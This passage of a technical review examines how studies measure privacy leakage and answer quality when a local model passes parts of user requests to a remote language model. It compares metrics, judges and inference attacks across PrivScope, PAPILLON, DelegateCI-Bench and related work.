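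The first stage can also cause errors, because it freezes spans after testing them one at a time. Liu and colleagues found that the effects of removing details don't just add up. They took 384 prompts with five sensitive statements each, removed statements singly and in pairs, and scored the answers with an automatic quality model. Removing health details together with interests or beliefs lowered the scores more, on average, than the two separate removals combined. The second stage of the search can handle cases like this, including Ana's two neighbourhoods, because it tests combinations.

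For other pairs, such as behaviour and social information, removing both did less damage than expected from removing each separately. Liu and colleagues interpret this as overlap between the details. But removing two overlapping details, such as the two neighbourhoods, should do more damage than expected, because either can stand in for the other until both are gone. Each detail might instead be confusing without the other, so the task could fail when only one is missing and succeed when both are. The first stage would then freeze both details, and the search would never try leaving them both out.

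## Counting the sensitive facts that reach the remote model

Most studies list the sensitive facts in each task and count how many appear in the payload, rather than searching for the minimum disclosure. Counting needs no extra calls to the remote model, but two reasonable ways of counting can give very different results for the same payload.

### Six numbers from one payload

Seeam and colleagues sort each task's sensitive facts by whether they come from the user's current request, the stored profile or the history of earlier tasks. A fact counts as revealed if the payload contains it word for word or in an equally specific paraphrase.

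Suppose a user asks for a dentist and mentions four sensitive facts: tooth pain, antidepressants, a night shift and a court date. The working state holds eight more, six in the profile (name, phone number, home address, date of birth, insurance number and card number) and two from earlier tasks (the name of a dermatology clinic and the user's free hours for a client meeting). The local model sends a payload containing three of these 12 facts: the tooth pain, the night shift and the name of the dermatology clinic.

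| Metric | What it measures | This task |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage rate | Share of tasks that reveal at least one sensitive fact | Counts as a full leak |
| Leakage severity | Average share of a task's sensitive facts revealed | 3 of 12, or 25% |
| State leakage rate | Share of tasks that reveal at least one profile or history fact | Counts as a full leak |
| State leakage severity | Average share of profile and history facts revealed | 1 of 8, or 12.5% |
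| Injection severity | Average share of stored facts that the local model added and the user had not mentioned | 1 of 8, or 12.5% |
| Weighted severity | Severity with direct identifiers counting for more | Depends on the weights |

Injection severity differs from state severity only when a stored fact also appears in the request. If the user had named the clinic, state severity would still be 12.5%, but injection severity would be zero.

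Seeam and colleagues don't give the weights they use for weighted severity. Suppose, for illustration, that the name, phone number, insurance number and card number each count three times and the other eight facts count once, for a total of 20. The payload above scores 3 out of 20, or 15%. If it contained the insurance number instead of the clinic, it would score 5 out of 20, or 25%. The unweighted severity is 25% in both cases.

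None of the six metrics measures whether the remote model needed the sensitive fact it received. Seeam and colleagues drew from a list of sensitive details that includes "near downtown" and "weekends only", which could help in a search for an appointment. A payload can therefore have a high leakage rate without any over-disclosure.

### Why the rate and the severity can disagree

A treatment that reduces the revealed facts from 10 of 12 to 1 of 12 in every task leaves the leakage rate at 100%, while the severity falls from 83% to 8%. The rate also depends on how many facts the researchers list. If a payload reveals each of n facts independently with probability p, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 20%, the chance is 49% for 3 facts and 93% for 12, so leakage rates from benchmarks with different numbers of facts per task aren't comparable.

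Seeam and colleagues tested their minimisation system, PrivScope, on 100 requests for medical appointments, and the results depended heavily on the choice of metric.

| Metric | Unprotected | PrivScope | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage rate | 96.0% | 88.0% | 8% |
| Leakage severity | 81.2% | 56.0% | 31% |
| State leakage rate | 100.0% | 92.0% | 8% |
| State leakage severity | 9.5% | 3.3% | 65% |
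| Weighted severity | 9.9% | 3.1% | 69% |
| Injection severity | 5.1% | 0.3% | 94% |

The system seems to do very little when judged by leakage rate, even though it nearly eliminates injection severity. The two measures differ more sharply for redaction with Microsoft's Presidio tool, which left the state leakage rate at 100% but cut state severity by almost half, to 4.9%.

The rate is more informative when a single fact, such as a concern about a sexually transmitted disease, is enough to cause harm. Severity better shows how much material a provider could use to build a profile.

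### The counts in PAPILLON and DelegateCI-Bench

Siyan and colleagues use a single number for PAPILLON, the share of a request's private units that reach the remote model:

Leak(q′, p₁…pₙ) = (1/n) × Σ f(q′, pⱼ)

Here q′ is the prompt sent to the remote model, p₁ to pₙ are the private units in the user's request, and f is 1 if a judge model finds the unit in the prompt and 0 otherwise. This is the same as leakage severity for a system with no working state. The paper's best version, with tuned prompts and Llama-3.1-8B as the local model, averaged 7.5% on this measure across 237 test requests.

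Huang and colleagues count only non-essential sensitive facts in DelegateCI-Bench, so their numbers come closer to measuring over-disclosure. Their sample-level rate is the share of requests in which at least one such fact reaches the remote model, and their item-level rate is the share of such facts that reach it. The rewriter they trained had rates of 8.0% and 2.2%, respectively, on general requests, and 4.2% and 1.5% on medical ones. They abbreviate the sample-level rate to SLR, which Seeam and colleagues use for the state leakage rate, so readers could easily mistake the two for the same measure.

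One result in DelegateCI-Bench looks like an error. For PAPILLON with Llama-3.1-8B on general requests, the item-level rate is 4.6%, above the sample-level rate of 3.0%. This is impossible if the item-level rate is an average over the same requests, because a request that reveals something counts as one in the sample-level rate and at most one in the item-level rate, and every other request counts as zero in both. If Huang and colleagues pooled all the items, it could happen only if the leaking requests had about one and a half times as many non-essential facts as the average request and revealed nearly all of them.

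Pooling facts across requests can change the measured leak rate considerably. If one request contains a single private fact, which leaks, and another contains nine, none of which leak, the average rate per request is 50%, but the pooled rate is 10%.

### Who lists the facts

Researchers can only count the sensitive facts they have listed. Seeam and colleagues chose the facts for each request in advance and told a model to include them word for word, so they already had a list. Researchers who start with real text have to find the sensitive facts in it.

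Siyan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini redact each request and treated whatever it removed as the list of private units, so the list covers only explicit identifiers. Their baseline of sending the redacted requests to the remote model was guaranteed to show the 0% leakage they report, because the redaction had already removed everything on the list.

Ryu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *P2Skill*, later reused these lists to test a system that splits a request between a local and a remote model. In 19 of the 600 requests they selected, none of the listed units appeared in the text. They counted only the 1,463 listed units that did appear, and they acknowledge that this count misses identifying details outside the lists.

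*Beyond Direct Identifiers* (Li, Yu and Hirschberg, 2026), by three of PAPILLON's authors, collected 166 real requests in which users disclosed something about themselves. Some contained no direct identifiers, though a combination of traits might still identify the user. PAPILLON's formula can't score these requests because it would have to divide by zero.

A model asked to find a wider range of disclosures makes other errors. On 50 synthetic texts that people had marked up, GPT-5-mini found 79% of the disclosures, and about a third of what it reported was wrong. A low leakage figure may therefore mean that the payload revealed little or that the list was short.

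### What counts as a match

Once there is a list, a researcher needs a rule for deciding whether the payload contains each fact. Suppose the fact is "night shift".

| Wording in the payload | Exact string | All the words present | Same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I work a night shift" | Match | Match | Match |
| "My shift runs through the night" | No match | Match | Match |
| "I work from 10 pm to 6 am" | No match | No match | Probably a match |
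| "I have unusual working hours" | No match | No match | Depends on whether abstractions count |

Ryu and colleagues count sensitive facts by matching exact strings, ignoring capitalization. Anyone can repeat this count and get the same answer, but it misses paraphrases and can match by accident, as when "Ann" appears inside "annual".

Huang and colleagues count a fact as disclosed if it matches the rewritten request by either word overlap or BERTScore. Word overlap is the share of the fact's content words that appear in the request, and BERTScore is an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. In training, they penalised their rewriter for any non-essential fact with full word overlap or a BERTScore above 0.3. They tested it with the same two measures, so its low scores partly reflect that it was trained to score low on them.

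When GPT-4o-mini judged the rewrites instead, it found at least one privacy problem in 68.4% of them. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 8.0% and 4.2% above, because the judge also counted facts that someone could infer and combinations of clues that could identify a person (the largest category). It found direct leaks, meaning sensitive details copied almost word for word, in 23.0% of the rewrites. Some of these may have been details the task needed, because the judge wasn't limited to the non-essential list.

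Seeam and colleagues don't count an abstraction as a leak, so giving a city in place of an exact address scores zero. This fairly credits the agent for sharing less detail. However, a neighbourhood and a whole region both score zero too, although the neighbourhood reveals much more about where someone lives. Measuring that difference requires testing what an attacker could infer.

### How reliable a model judge is

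Siyan and colleagues checked their leakage judge against human judgment on 50 requests. Five participants saw the private units, the prompt PAPILLON had written, and the number of units the judge had found in that prompt. They then said whether they agreed with the number. A majority agreed in 86% of cases.

In five of the seven disagreements, the judge reported a leak in a prompt that revealed nothing. The judge marked 25 of the 50 prompts as leaking, and people considered a fifth of those clean. False alarms make a system look less private than it is, which is safer than missing leaks.

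The check was small, and showing people the judge's answer first may have made them more likely to agree with it. The check also took the list of private units as given, so it provides no evidence about facts missing from the list.

Ryu and colleagues tested the judge without human raters. They gave GPT-4o the same judging prompt with unaltered requests, which by definition contained every listed identifier. The judge found 97.0% of the identifiers. Some of the misses may be intended, because the prompt tells the judge to answer "no" for celebrity names.

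On treated requests, the judge's count was sometimes higher than the exact-string count and sometimes lower. After redaction with Presidio, string matching found 46.4% of the identifiers and the judge found 49.4%. For PAPILLON with a small Gemma 4 model, string matching found 78.8% and the judge 71.3%, although the string count averaged three runs and the judge scored only one. A difference of a few percentage points between two studies could therefore come entirely from how they match identifiers.

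Changing the judge may have a larger effect. Both PAPILLON studies measured the untuned system on the same 237 requests with the same remote model, but Li and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as the judge, which is newer than any model in the original study.

| Local model | Leakage in the 2024 study | Leakage in the 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.8% | 44.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.8% | 29.1% |
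| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.4% | 24.9% |

The new figures are higher for all three local models, but the models rank in the same order. Other changes in the set-up could also have contributed to the increase. Rankings within one study are probably more reliable than the percentages, and anyone comparing treatments should rescore all the payloads with the same judge.

### Counting across several calls

An agent may call the remote model several times for one task. Suppose a task has four sensitive facts and the agent makes three calls, each revealing a different fact. Each call has a severity of 25%, but the provider has learned 75% of the facts. If all three calls reveal the same fact, the provider has learned only 25%.

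Hui, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-R1*, handle this by pooling all the prompts sent for a request:

Leakage(Q′, P) = (1/|P|) × Σ 1(pᵢ ∈ Q′)

P is the set of private units in the request, |P| is their number, and Q′ is the set of all prompts sent to the remote model. The term 1(pᵢ ∈ Q′) equals 1 if any of those prompts contains the unit pᵢ, so a unit sent five times counts once. Counting across all prompts suits an honest-but-curious provider, which can read every call. The measure covers only one request, so it doesn't show what the provider could learn from a month of requests.

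The system splits a request into sentences, and a small trained router sends each one to either the local or the remote model. The local model then combines the results. During training, the router gained a point when a judge rated the final answer at least as good as a reference answer, and lost five times the square of the leakage.

Hui and colleagues tested it on PAPILLON's requests and on 204 medical requests, made from anonymised conversations to which GPT-5 had added invented names, places and record numbers. They compared it with PAPILLON and with a basic router that had learned only to keep on the device every sentence that contained a private unit. Quality in the table is the share of answers the judge rated at least as good as the reference.

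| Local model and system | Quality, general | Leakage, general | Quality, medical | Leakage, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, PAPILLON | 58.0% | 39.3% | 45.1% | 42.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, basic router | 52.5% | 2.0% | 40.8% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Privacy-R1 | 62.5% | 25.0% | 75.3% | 18.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PAPILLON | 85.5% | 7.5% | 82.0% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, basic router | 78.5% | 1.0% | 70.5% | 2.5% |
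| Llama-3.1-8B, Privacy-R1 | 86.1% | 4.5% | 89.5% | 5.1% |

Privacy-R1 produced better answers than PAPILLON and leaked less. The basic router leaked much less than either but produced worse answers. Privacy-R1 therefore gets some of its quality by sending private facts that the basic router would have kept on the device.

The comparison with using no remote model is less reliable. Hui and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B alone reached 71.8% on the general requests, whereas Siyan and colleagues measured 81.5%. Hui and colleagues' "always local" scores are probably not local-only results, because for all four local models that appear in both papers, they are identical to the earlier paper's scores for PAPILLON before tuning, which did use a remote model. With 81.5% as the baseline, Privacy-R1's gain from delegating shrinks from 14.3 points to 4.6.

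Hui and colleagues also show that an average can hide requests that expose most of their private units. They trained a second version with a penalty proportional to leakage instead of its square. On the medical requests, with Qwen2-7B as the local model, quality was almost the same, at 88.1% compared with 88.4%. But the second version exposed more than 80% of the private units in 16.2% of requests, compared with 1.1% for the original.

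Average leakage for the original version was 12.0%. The paper gives no average for the second version, but it must be at least 13%, since 16.2% of requests each exposed over 80% of their units. Two systems could therefore have nearly equal severity even though one exposes almost everything in one request out of six. Reporting the share of tasks above a high threshold, as Hui and colleagues do, would show that difference.

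### PrivScope's figures don't fit its definitions

Seeam and colleagues define the leakage rate over all annotated facts, including those in the working state. Any task that reveals a fact in the working state should therefore count towards both the overall rate and the state rate, so the state rate cannot be higher than the overall rate. But in their results it is higher for every treatment. Without protection, the state rate is 100% and the overall rate is 96%. With PrivScope, they are 92% and 88%.

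The severity figures have the same problem. If every unprotected task revealed at least one stored fact, and the average share revealed was only 9.5%, the tasks must have averaged at least ten stored facts each. The requests contained only three or four sensitive facts each. Even if the payload revealed all four of those and one of ten stored facts, the overall severity would be 5 out of 14, or about 36%, far below the reported 81.2%.

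The simplest explanation is that the overall rate and severity cover only facts in the user's request, although the paper describes the severity as aggregating all sources. The weighted severity probably covers only stored facts, because it stays close to the state severity for every treatment. If so, none of the six numbers covers the whole payload.

Seeam and colleagues also report that PrivScope reduced profile leakage from 17.7% to 0.0%. This is compatible with a 92% state leakage rate, because the working state also includes the user's task history. In the dental example, the payload revealed none of the six profile facts but still counted as a state leak because it named the dermatology clinic. If both of PrivScope's figures are right, 92% of its payloads contained at least one fact that was also in the task history.

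This may be less serious than it sounds, because injection severity was only 0.3%. Most of those history facts had probably also appeared in the user's current request, and the local model may not have taken them from storage. The 0.3% figure isn't exact, since the paper elsewhere reports 0.0% for all five local models tested, including the one that scores 0.3% in the main results.

A reader can reasonably conclude that PrivScope kept the listed profile facts from reaching the remote model in these 100 tasks, and that it greatly reduced the number of stored facts added that the user hadn't mentioned. Comparisons between treatments on any one metric are probably sound too, provided the researchers scored every treatment the same way. But the results don't show what share of all sensitive facts reached the remote model, or that PrivScope stopped information in the working state from reaching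 it. Answering either question would require the counts for each task, separated by source.

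## What can be inferred from what is still sent

A leak count gives an abstraction zero even if the provider could easily guess the original value. If the payload mentions "a skin clinic near the harbour" and there is only one, leaving out the clinic's name hides very little. Because a leak count scores each fact separately, it also misses details that are harmless alone but identify someone in combination. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that zip code, birth date and gender were enough to single out 87% of the US population. A filter that removes only names, phone numbers and account numbers would leave all three in the payload.

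### Guessing what was hidden

Seeam and colleagues tested each treatment by having a language model try to recover the user's private values. This attacker saw only the treated payload, without the original request or the profile, and could answer "unknown". A second model, the judge, scored each guess against the truth, giving 1 for an exact or nearly exact answer, 0.5 for a partly correct one, and 0 for anything wrong, missing or too vague. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the attacker and GPT-4o-mini the judge in the first round, and they swapped roles in the second. The recovery rate is the average of the two rounds.

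| Treatment | Recovery rate |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| Rewriting | 39.6% |
| Redaction with Presidio | 29.3% |
| Minimisation with PrivScope | 23.1% |

Seeam and colleagues call this "re-identification risk", although the attacker doesn't have to identify the user. The attacker also gets credit for copying values still in the payload, so the rate doesn't measure inference alone. Because partly recovered values earn half marks, a score of 23.1% could mean that the attacker recovered about a quarter of the values exactly, or nearly half of them partly.

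The recovery rates also seem to cover different facts from the leak counts, so subtracting one percentage from the other would be a mistake. PrivScope's payloads had a leakage severity of 56%. If the recovery test had scored the same facts, an attacker could have scored well above 23.1% by copying them from the payloads.

PrivScope had a large advantage over rewriting with all five local models. Its recovery rates were 19.4% to 23.8%, compared with 43.4% to 65.2% for rewriting. Its advantage over Presidio is less certain because it is only about 6 points, and the same set-up seems to have given results almost 4 points apart in two tests. Rewriting with Llama 3.2 scored 39.6% in the main results but at least 43.4% in the test of five local models.

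### Abstraction and redaction under attack

Abstracting a value leaves the remote model some useful information, but that information can also help an attacker infer the original value. In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li attacked the minimal prompts their search had found. They used two models from 2024, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemini Flash 1.5.

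In the span-by-span test, the attacker received the treated text and a list of the replacements in it, such as NAME1 or "a city in the U.S.". For each replacement, it could guess the original string once or answer "unknown".

| Dataset | Abstracted spans recovered | Redacted spans recovered |
|---|---|---|
| CaseHOLD (legal questions) | 9.2% | 5.0% |
| MedQA (medical questions) | 5.6% | 2.7% |
| ShareGPT (chats) | 14.9% | 5.1% |
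| WildChat (chats) | 11.9% | 7.7% |

Redaction was safer than abstraction on every dataset, but part of the gap may come from the choice of spans. The search tried redaction first, so it tended to abstract the spans the task needed. Those spans were probably more closely tied to the rest of the text, and so easier to guess from it. A fairer test would compare redacting and abstracting the same span in the same prompt.

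The recovery rates also don't count what an abstraction reveals openly. In the researchers' example, "CMU" becomes "a prestigious American university". An attacker who can't name the university scores zero but still learns its country and something about the user's education.

In the type-by-type test, the attacker received a text and a list of types of information, and could guess up to three exact strings for each type. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li ran the same attacker on the original and treated texts. On WildChat, the success rate of its first guess fell from 90.3% to 0% for names, from 89.8% to 2.2% for places, and from 85.4% to 8.0% for occupations.

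The test may mostly measure whether the string is still in the text, so the protection may be weaker than it looks. For the patient's gender in the medical questions, the attacker's success rate fell from 100% to 11.6%. Tossing a coin to choose between "man" and "woman" should succeed much more often than that, and allowing three guesses didn't raise the rate. Exact matching may have rejected correct answers in other words, such as "female" for "woman", or the attacker may have avoided guessing words that weren't in the text. In either case, 11.6% understates how often a provider could tell the patient's gender.

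### Harmless details that add up

Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to check each treated request for four kinds of privacy leak. A direct leak repeats a sensitive detail nearly word for word, and a semantic leak paraphrases it. An inferential leak lets a reader work the detail out from common knowledge. A combination leak contains several clues that together narrow the possibilities to a small, identifiable group.

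| System | Direct | Semantic | Inferential | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILLON | 15.8% | 4.2% | 12.8% | 50.8% |
| Presidio | 51.8% | 2.6% | 10.6% | 34.6% |
| Ngong and colleagues' rewriting | 21.0% | 2.4% | 7.5% | 39.2% |
| Huang and colleagues' trained rewriter | 23.0% | 2.2% | 8.0% | 39.6% |

PAPILLON paraphrases heavily, which removes the exact wording but keeps related details that together can point to someone. Presidio replaces names and dates with placeholders but does not change diagnoses or device names. Counting only direct leaks, PAPILLON looks more than three times as private as Presidio, but the judge found a combination leak in half of PAPILLON's rewrites.

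It is less clear that PAPILLON is really worse than Presidio on combinations. The judge could put a request in several categories but rarely did. If direct and combination leaks occurred independently, about 18% of Presidio's outputs would contain both, but the judge found two or more categories of any kind in only 12.2%. It may have tended to stop at the first obvious problem, which would lower Presidio's combination figure the most because Presidio had the most direct leaks.

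The judge also assessed whether the clues narrowed the possibilities enough without trying to identify anyone. It used no population figures or list of candidates.

### Details the user never mentioned

Rewriting can also add sensitive details. Huang and colleagues found details that the original request didn't support in 7.2% of all rewrites. The rate was 9.2% for PAPILLON and 6.6% for their own rewriter. One request described a young child who suddenly turned pale and stopped running, and the rewrite added that the child was "playing with a pet Chihuahua".

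An invented detail reveals nothing true about the user, but the provider can't tell it's false and may add it to a profile. The detail could also mislead the remote model. A leak count won't find the error, because it starts from a list of true facts. Redaction avoids the problem by only deleting or masking text. Seeam and colleagues' system guards against invented details by tracing each item to the user's request or the working state. Any item it can't trace stays on the device.

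### Counting the people who fit

Another way to measure combinations is to estimate how many people fit everything in the payload. The idea comes from k-anonymity, a standard for publishing databases. A table is k-anonymous if each record looks the same as at least k − 1 others on traits such as age and gender. Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, adapted this to a single text, with no database to compare it with:

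k = n × P(X₁, …, Xⱼ)

Here n is the size of the population, X₁ to Xⱼ are the traits that the text discloses, and P is the share of the population that has all of them. The BRANCH method uses a language model to order the traits, decide which depend on which, and estimate one share at a time.

Li and colleagues used a simplified version of BRANCH to score the prompts that PAPILLON sends to the remote model. They put k on a log scale, using 400 million English speakers as the maximum:

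score = 100 × log₂(k) / log₂(400,000,000)

Without the logarithm, 1,000 people and 100,000 people would both score close to zero. Suppose a payload reveals the user's city, neighbourhood, night shift and rare condition. With made-up shares, the calculation goes like this:

| Detail added | Share of the remaining people | People who fit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | – | 500,000 | 66.3 |
| Neighbourhood | 10% | 50,000 | 54.6 |
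| Night shift | 5% | 2,500 | 39.5 |
| Rare condition | 0.2% | 5 | 8.1 |

Each share has to be a share of the people who match the details already counted, not of the whole population. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, the writer is autistic and has social anxiety. The model o3-mini used a rate of 10% for social anxiety, but the rate among autistic people is about 50%, so this error alone made k five times too small.

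The best version of BRANCH came within a factor of five of the human annotators' figure for 72.6% of texts. For its two strongest versions, about 12% of estimates were more than five times the annotators' figure, which makes a text look safer than it is. Zheng and colleagues point out that k = 1, even when accurate, means that someone who already knows these facts about the user, such as a friend, could recognise the user, not that any stranger could.

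### Why the scores barely moved

Li and colleagues tuned PAPILLON's prompts to improve both this score and the quality of the answers. They tested six local models before and after tuning. Nine of the 12 average scores fell between 93.7 and 96.0, although the share of identifiers leaked in those nine cases ranged from 11.0% to 63.0%. The other three scores were 72.5 before tuning and 74.0 after for Llama-3.2-1B, and 89.4 after tuning for Qwen2.5-7B.

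They suggest that the estimator's fallback value explains this. If a prompt contains no disclosures, or none that the estimator can put a number on, k can default to the full 400 million and the score to 100. They didn't measure how often this happened.

The fallback treats a disclosure as safe when there are no statistics for it. For example, "the only cellist in my village" may describe one person, but no census counts village cellists. The instructions for extracting disclosures also exclude phone numbers, email addresses and full addresses, so a payload containing only a phone number could get a perfect score. This helps explain why the scores didn't follow the leakage of identifiers, and it means that k can only supplement a leak count.

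Averaging also hides the worst cases. An average score of 95 could mean that every prompt fits about 150 million people, or that 19 out of 20 prompts scored 100 and the last scored zero because it fits only its author (k = 1).

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't calibrated the estimates against real statistics. The figures come from what GPT-5-mini learned in training. They did check that requests with more identifiers tended to have a lower k, but they note that this is true by construction. Zheng and colleagues tested their human annotators more rigorously by having them estimate the sizes of 100 groups with known totals, such as the government workers in one city. The annotators were off by 22% on average. Running the automatic estimator on similar groups would show how far to trust it.

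### Stronger attackers and outside data

One attacker's success rate is only a lower bound on the risk, because another attacker may succeed where it failed. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026), three models with web search attacked the same anonymised texts. GPT-5.4-mini re-identified 22.5%, GPT-5.1 15.9% and Gemini 3 Flash 11.8%. Gemini 3 Flash did better than GPT-5.1 on text that Presidio had redacted, but worse on several versions that a noise-based method had distorted. A different attacker might therefore change the ranking of treatments as well as the percentages.

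*AgentDoxx* (2026) used 15 model configurations as attackers and reports results for the most successful one on each text. The researchers masked the names and other named entities in a sample of transcripts whose subjects had already been identified by attackers. At least one attacker still identified the person in 85.3% of them. The sample excludes people whom no attacker could identify, so this isn't the risk for a typical user, but it suggests that masking names does little for people who are already identifiable. Reporting the best attacker's result is more realistic than averaging the results of two, as Seeam and colleagues did, because a curious provider can choose the attacker that works.

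These attackers could look things up. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) describes how agents identify a person by combining public information with details that identify nobody by themselves. Lermen and colleagues tested this on 338 users of the forum Hacker News. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, handles and links, and gave the result to an agent with web search. The agent correctly identified 226 users (67%), and about 90% of its identifications were right. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. These users had all publicly linked to their LinkedIn profiles, which probably made them easier to find than most people. The agent also identified 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews, although the researchers had to judge those matches by hand.

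One request for a dentist contains much less information than a posting history. But an agent sends many requests, and the provider may be able to link them through the user's account. A recovery test on single payloads can't measure what the linked requests reveal together. PrivScope's test also used invented users, so even an attacker with web search could not have identified a real person. If the account already includes the user's name, k matters little for that provider, and the greater risk is what else the provider can learn about the user.

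### Guessing without the payload

Recovery tests can also overstate what a payload reveals, because some guesses are right by chance. If a user wants a dentist, an attacker who guesses "tooth pain" will often be correct without reading the rest of the payload. The requests in PrivScope's tests drew medications from a list of three, so an attacker who had the list and knew the user took one of them could guess which one correctly a third of the time.

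The proper control is to run the same attacker with only the delegated subtask, such as "find a dentist". The provider has to learn that much anyway. The payload's own contribution is then:

gain = recovery rate with the treated payload − recovery rate with the subtask alone

The attacker should have to guess in both runs. If it can answer "unknown", it will probably do so more often when it has less information, and the control will look too weak.

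Seeam and colleagues report no such control. They compare each treatment with the unprotected payload, which shows how much of the attacker's success the treatment removed but not how much of the rest was guesswork. If the attacker could recover 15% of the values from the subtask alone, Presidio's payloads would have added 14.3 points and PrivScope's only 8.1, a much larger relative difference than the one between 29.3% and 23.1%. If it could recover 23%, PrivScope's payloads would have given this attacker almost nothing.

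## Deciding whether the task was still done

A researcher has to measure both disclosure and whether the task was still done. Papers often report the second as a single "utility" score, but researchers use that word for at least five different criteria, and a treatment can do well on one and badly on another.

Two of the criteria measure task success, or whether the result meets the task's own standard. The strictest is a verified answer or end state. For the medical questions in DelegateCI-Bench, Huang and colleagues check the final answer against the known correct one, and AGENTDAM checks the final state of the website. This requires knowing the right outcome in advance and misses anything the check doesn't cover, such as bad reasoning behind a correct answer. A looser criterion is whether a judge finds the reply usable. Seeam and colleagues count a task as successful if at least two of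 three judge models find usable candidates, options or next steps in the remote reply. The judges could pass a convincing list of practices that are too far away or don't exist.

Parity and overlap measure fidelity, or how close the protected result is to what the same workflow produces without protection. For parity, a judge decides whether the protected answer is at least as good as the unprotected one. A high parity score may only mean that both answers are poor. Overlap is the share of items in the unprotected result that reappear in the protected one, so the score falls when protection leads to different items, even if they are just as good.

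The last criterion, retention of essential spans, is the share of facts labelled essential that remain in the payload, regardless of the answer. It's easy to compute, but it depends on the labels and doesn't measure whether the facts helped. On Huang and colleagues' medical questions, Presidio's redacted payloads kept 95.3% of the essential spans, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 64.2%. With Llama-3.1-8B as the local model, PAPILLON kept 61.7% of the spans and answered 49.2% of the questions correctly, while the rewriting method of Ngong and colleagues kept only 41.9% and answered 62.8% correctly. This is partly because the local model still receives the whole question, and it answered 60.7% correctly by itself.

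### One search for a dentist, scored five ways

Suppose the user wants a dental appointment near home, at a practice that takes their insurance, at a time they are free. With the unprotected payload, the remote model lists practices A to E. The treated payload asks only for dental care in the user's neighbourhood, two facts the researcher has labelled essential. The table shows two possible outcomes of the treated run.

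| Criterion | Reply is a bare list of B, C, F, G and H | Reply describes A, B, C, D and J in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Verified end state | Pass: the local model books F, which suits the user | Fail: none of the five takes the user's insurance |
| Usable reply | Pass | Pass |
| Parity | Fail: the judge prefers the fuller unprotected reply | Pass: the judge sees no difference |
| Overlap | 2 of 5, or 40% | 4 of 5, or 80% |
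| Essential spans kept | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The first run got the user an appointment and the second didn't, but only the end state shows this. The second run scores higher on parity and overlap, and the two runs score the same on the other two criteria.

### How PAPILLON judges parity

PAPILLON's quality score depends on a judge model that answers yes or no to one question: is response A at least as good as response B? A judge's answer can depend on which response it sees first, so Siyan and colleagues ask twice:

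1. The judge sees the system's answer as A and the reference answer as B.
2. The judge sees the reference answer as A and the system's answer as B.
3. If the two verdicts differ, the score is 1 for a "yes" in step 1 and 0 for a "no". If they are the same, the score is 1.

| Is the system's answer at least as good? | Is the reference at least as good? | What this implies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
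| Yes | No | The system's answer is better | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | The answers are equally good | 1 |
| No | Yes | The reference is better | 0 |
| No | No | A contradiction | 1 |

Siyan and colleagues call any pair of matching verdicts inconsistent and treat it as a tie. But an accurate judge should answer yes both times when the answers are equally good. Two noes do contradict each other, because each answer would have to be worse than the other.

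The reference is the answer that ChatGPT or GPT-4 originally gave the real user, not a new answer from the same remote model. The score is therefore not quite fidelity as defined above, and a remote model can score below 100% on unprotected queries.

### How judge noise can look like parity

Only one of the four outcomes counts against the system, so a careless judge tends to raise the score. A judge that tossed a coin for each verdict would give a score of 75%, and one that always gave the same verdict would give 100%. PAPILLON's judge was clearly better than either, since one version of the system scored only 41.2%.

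Suppose the reference really is better, and the judge gets each verdict wrong with probability e, independently. The system scores 0 only if both verdicts are right, so:

chance of false parity = 1 − (1 − e)²

If the system's answer is better, it fails only when both verdicts are wrong, which has probability e². With e at 13%, that is less than 2%, whereas a worse answer passes 24% of the time. An equally good answer fails because of noise with probability e(1 − e), or about 11%. The net effect on the score therefore depends on how many answers are worse, equal or better.

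The 13% comes from a test of GPT-4o-mini, the model Siyan and colleagues used for most of their work. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had the model compare each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.3% of its verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict on that pair. The test was hard because the pairs were deliberately close in quality, and a verdict that differs from the most common one isn't always wrong.

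Yagubyan also reports that the first answer won on 21 of the 29 questions. A judge that favours the first answer would tend to say yes twice, which PAPILLON's procedure counts as parity. But Yagubyan describes shuffling the order between trials, so it's unclear whether this result reflects the order or a preference for one set of answers.

Newer judges seem steadier. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) describes 80 comparisons, each run ten times in both orders. The average flip rate was 6% to 8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 3% for Claude Haiku 4.5. If e were 3%, a worse answer would pass about 6% of the time.

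There is a reasonable case for counting inconsistent verdicts as ties. According to the review of earlier work in *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), these verdicts are concentrated on pairs of similar quality, where people also disagree, so many of the pairs may really be ties. But removing details from a payload could make many answers slightly worse, and this rule would often give those answers full marks.

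A researcher can reduce the problem by reporting the four outcomes separately, which Siyan and colleagues don't do. Having the judge compare two unprotected answers to the same request would also help. Huang and colleagues use GPT-4o's unprotected answer as the reference and set the unprotected score at 100%, but a second unprotected answer might not reach 100% against the first. Their results also suggest that parity is a lenient standard. Qwen2.5-1.5B, working alone, scored 71.8% for parity with GPT-4o on general requests but got only 34.0% of the medical questions right. The tasks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

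### Checking the judge against people

Siyan and colleagues tested their parity score on 50 pairs of answers, each with one answer from Llama-3-8B and one from the original GPT model. For each pair, five or seven people chose the better answer or called it a tie.

| Judge's score | Pairs | What counted as agreement | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference better) | 24 | People preferred the reference | 70.8% |
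| 1 (at least as good) | 26 | People preferred Llama's answer or called it a tie | 65.4% |

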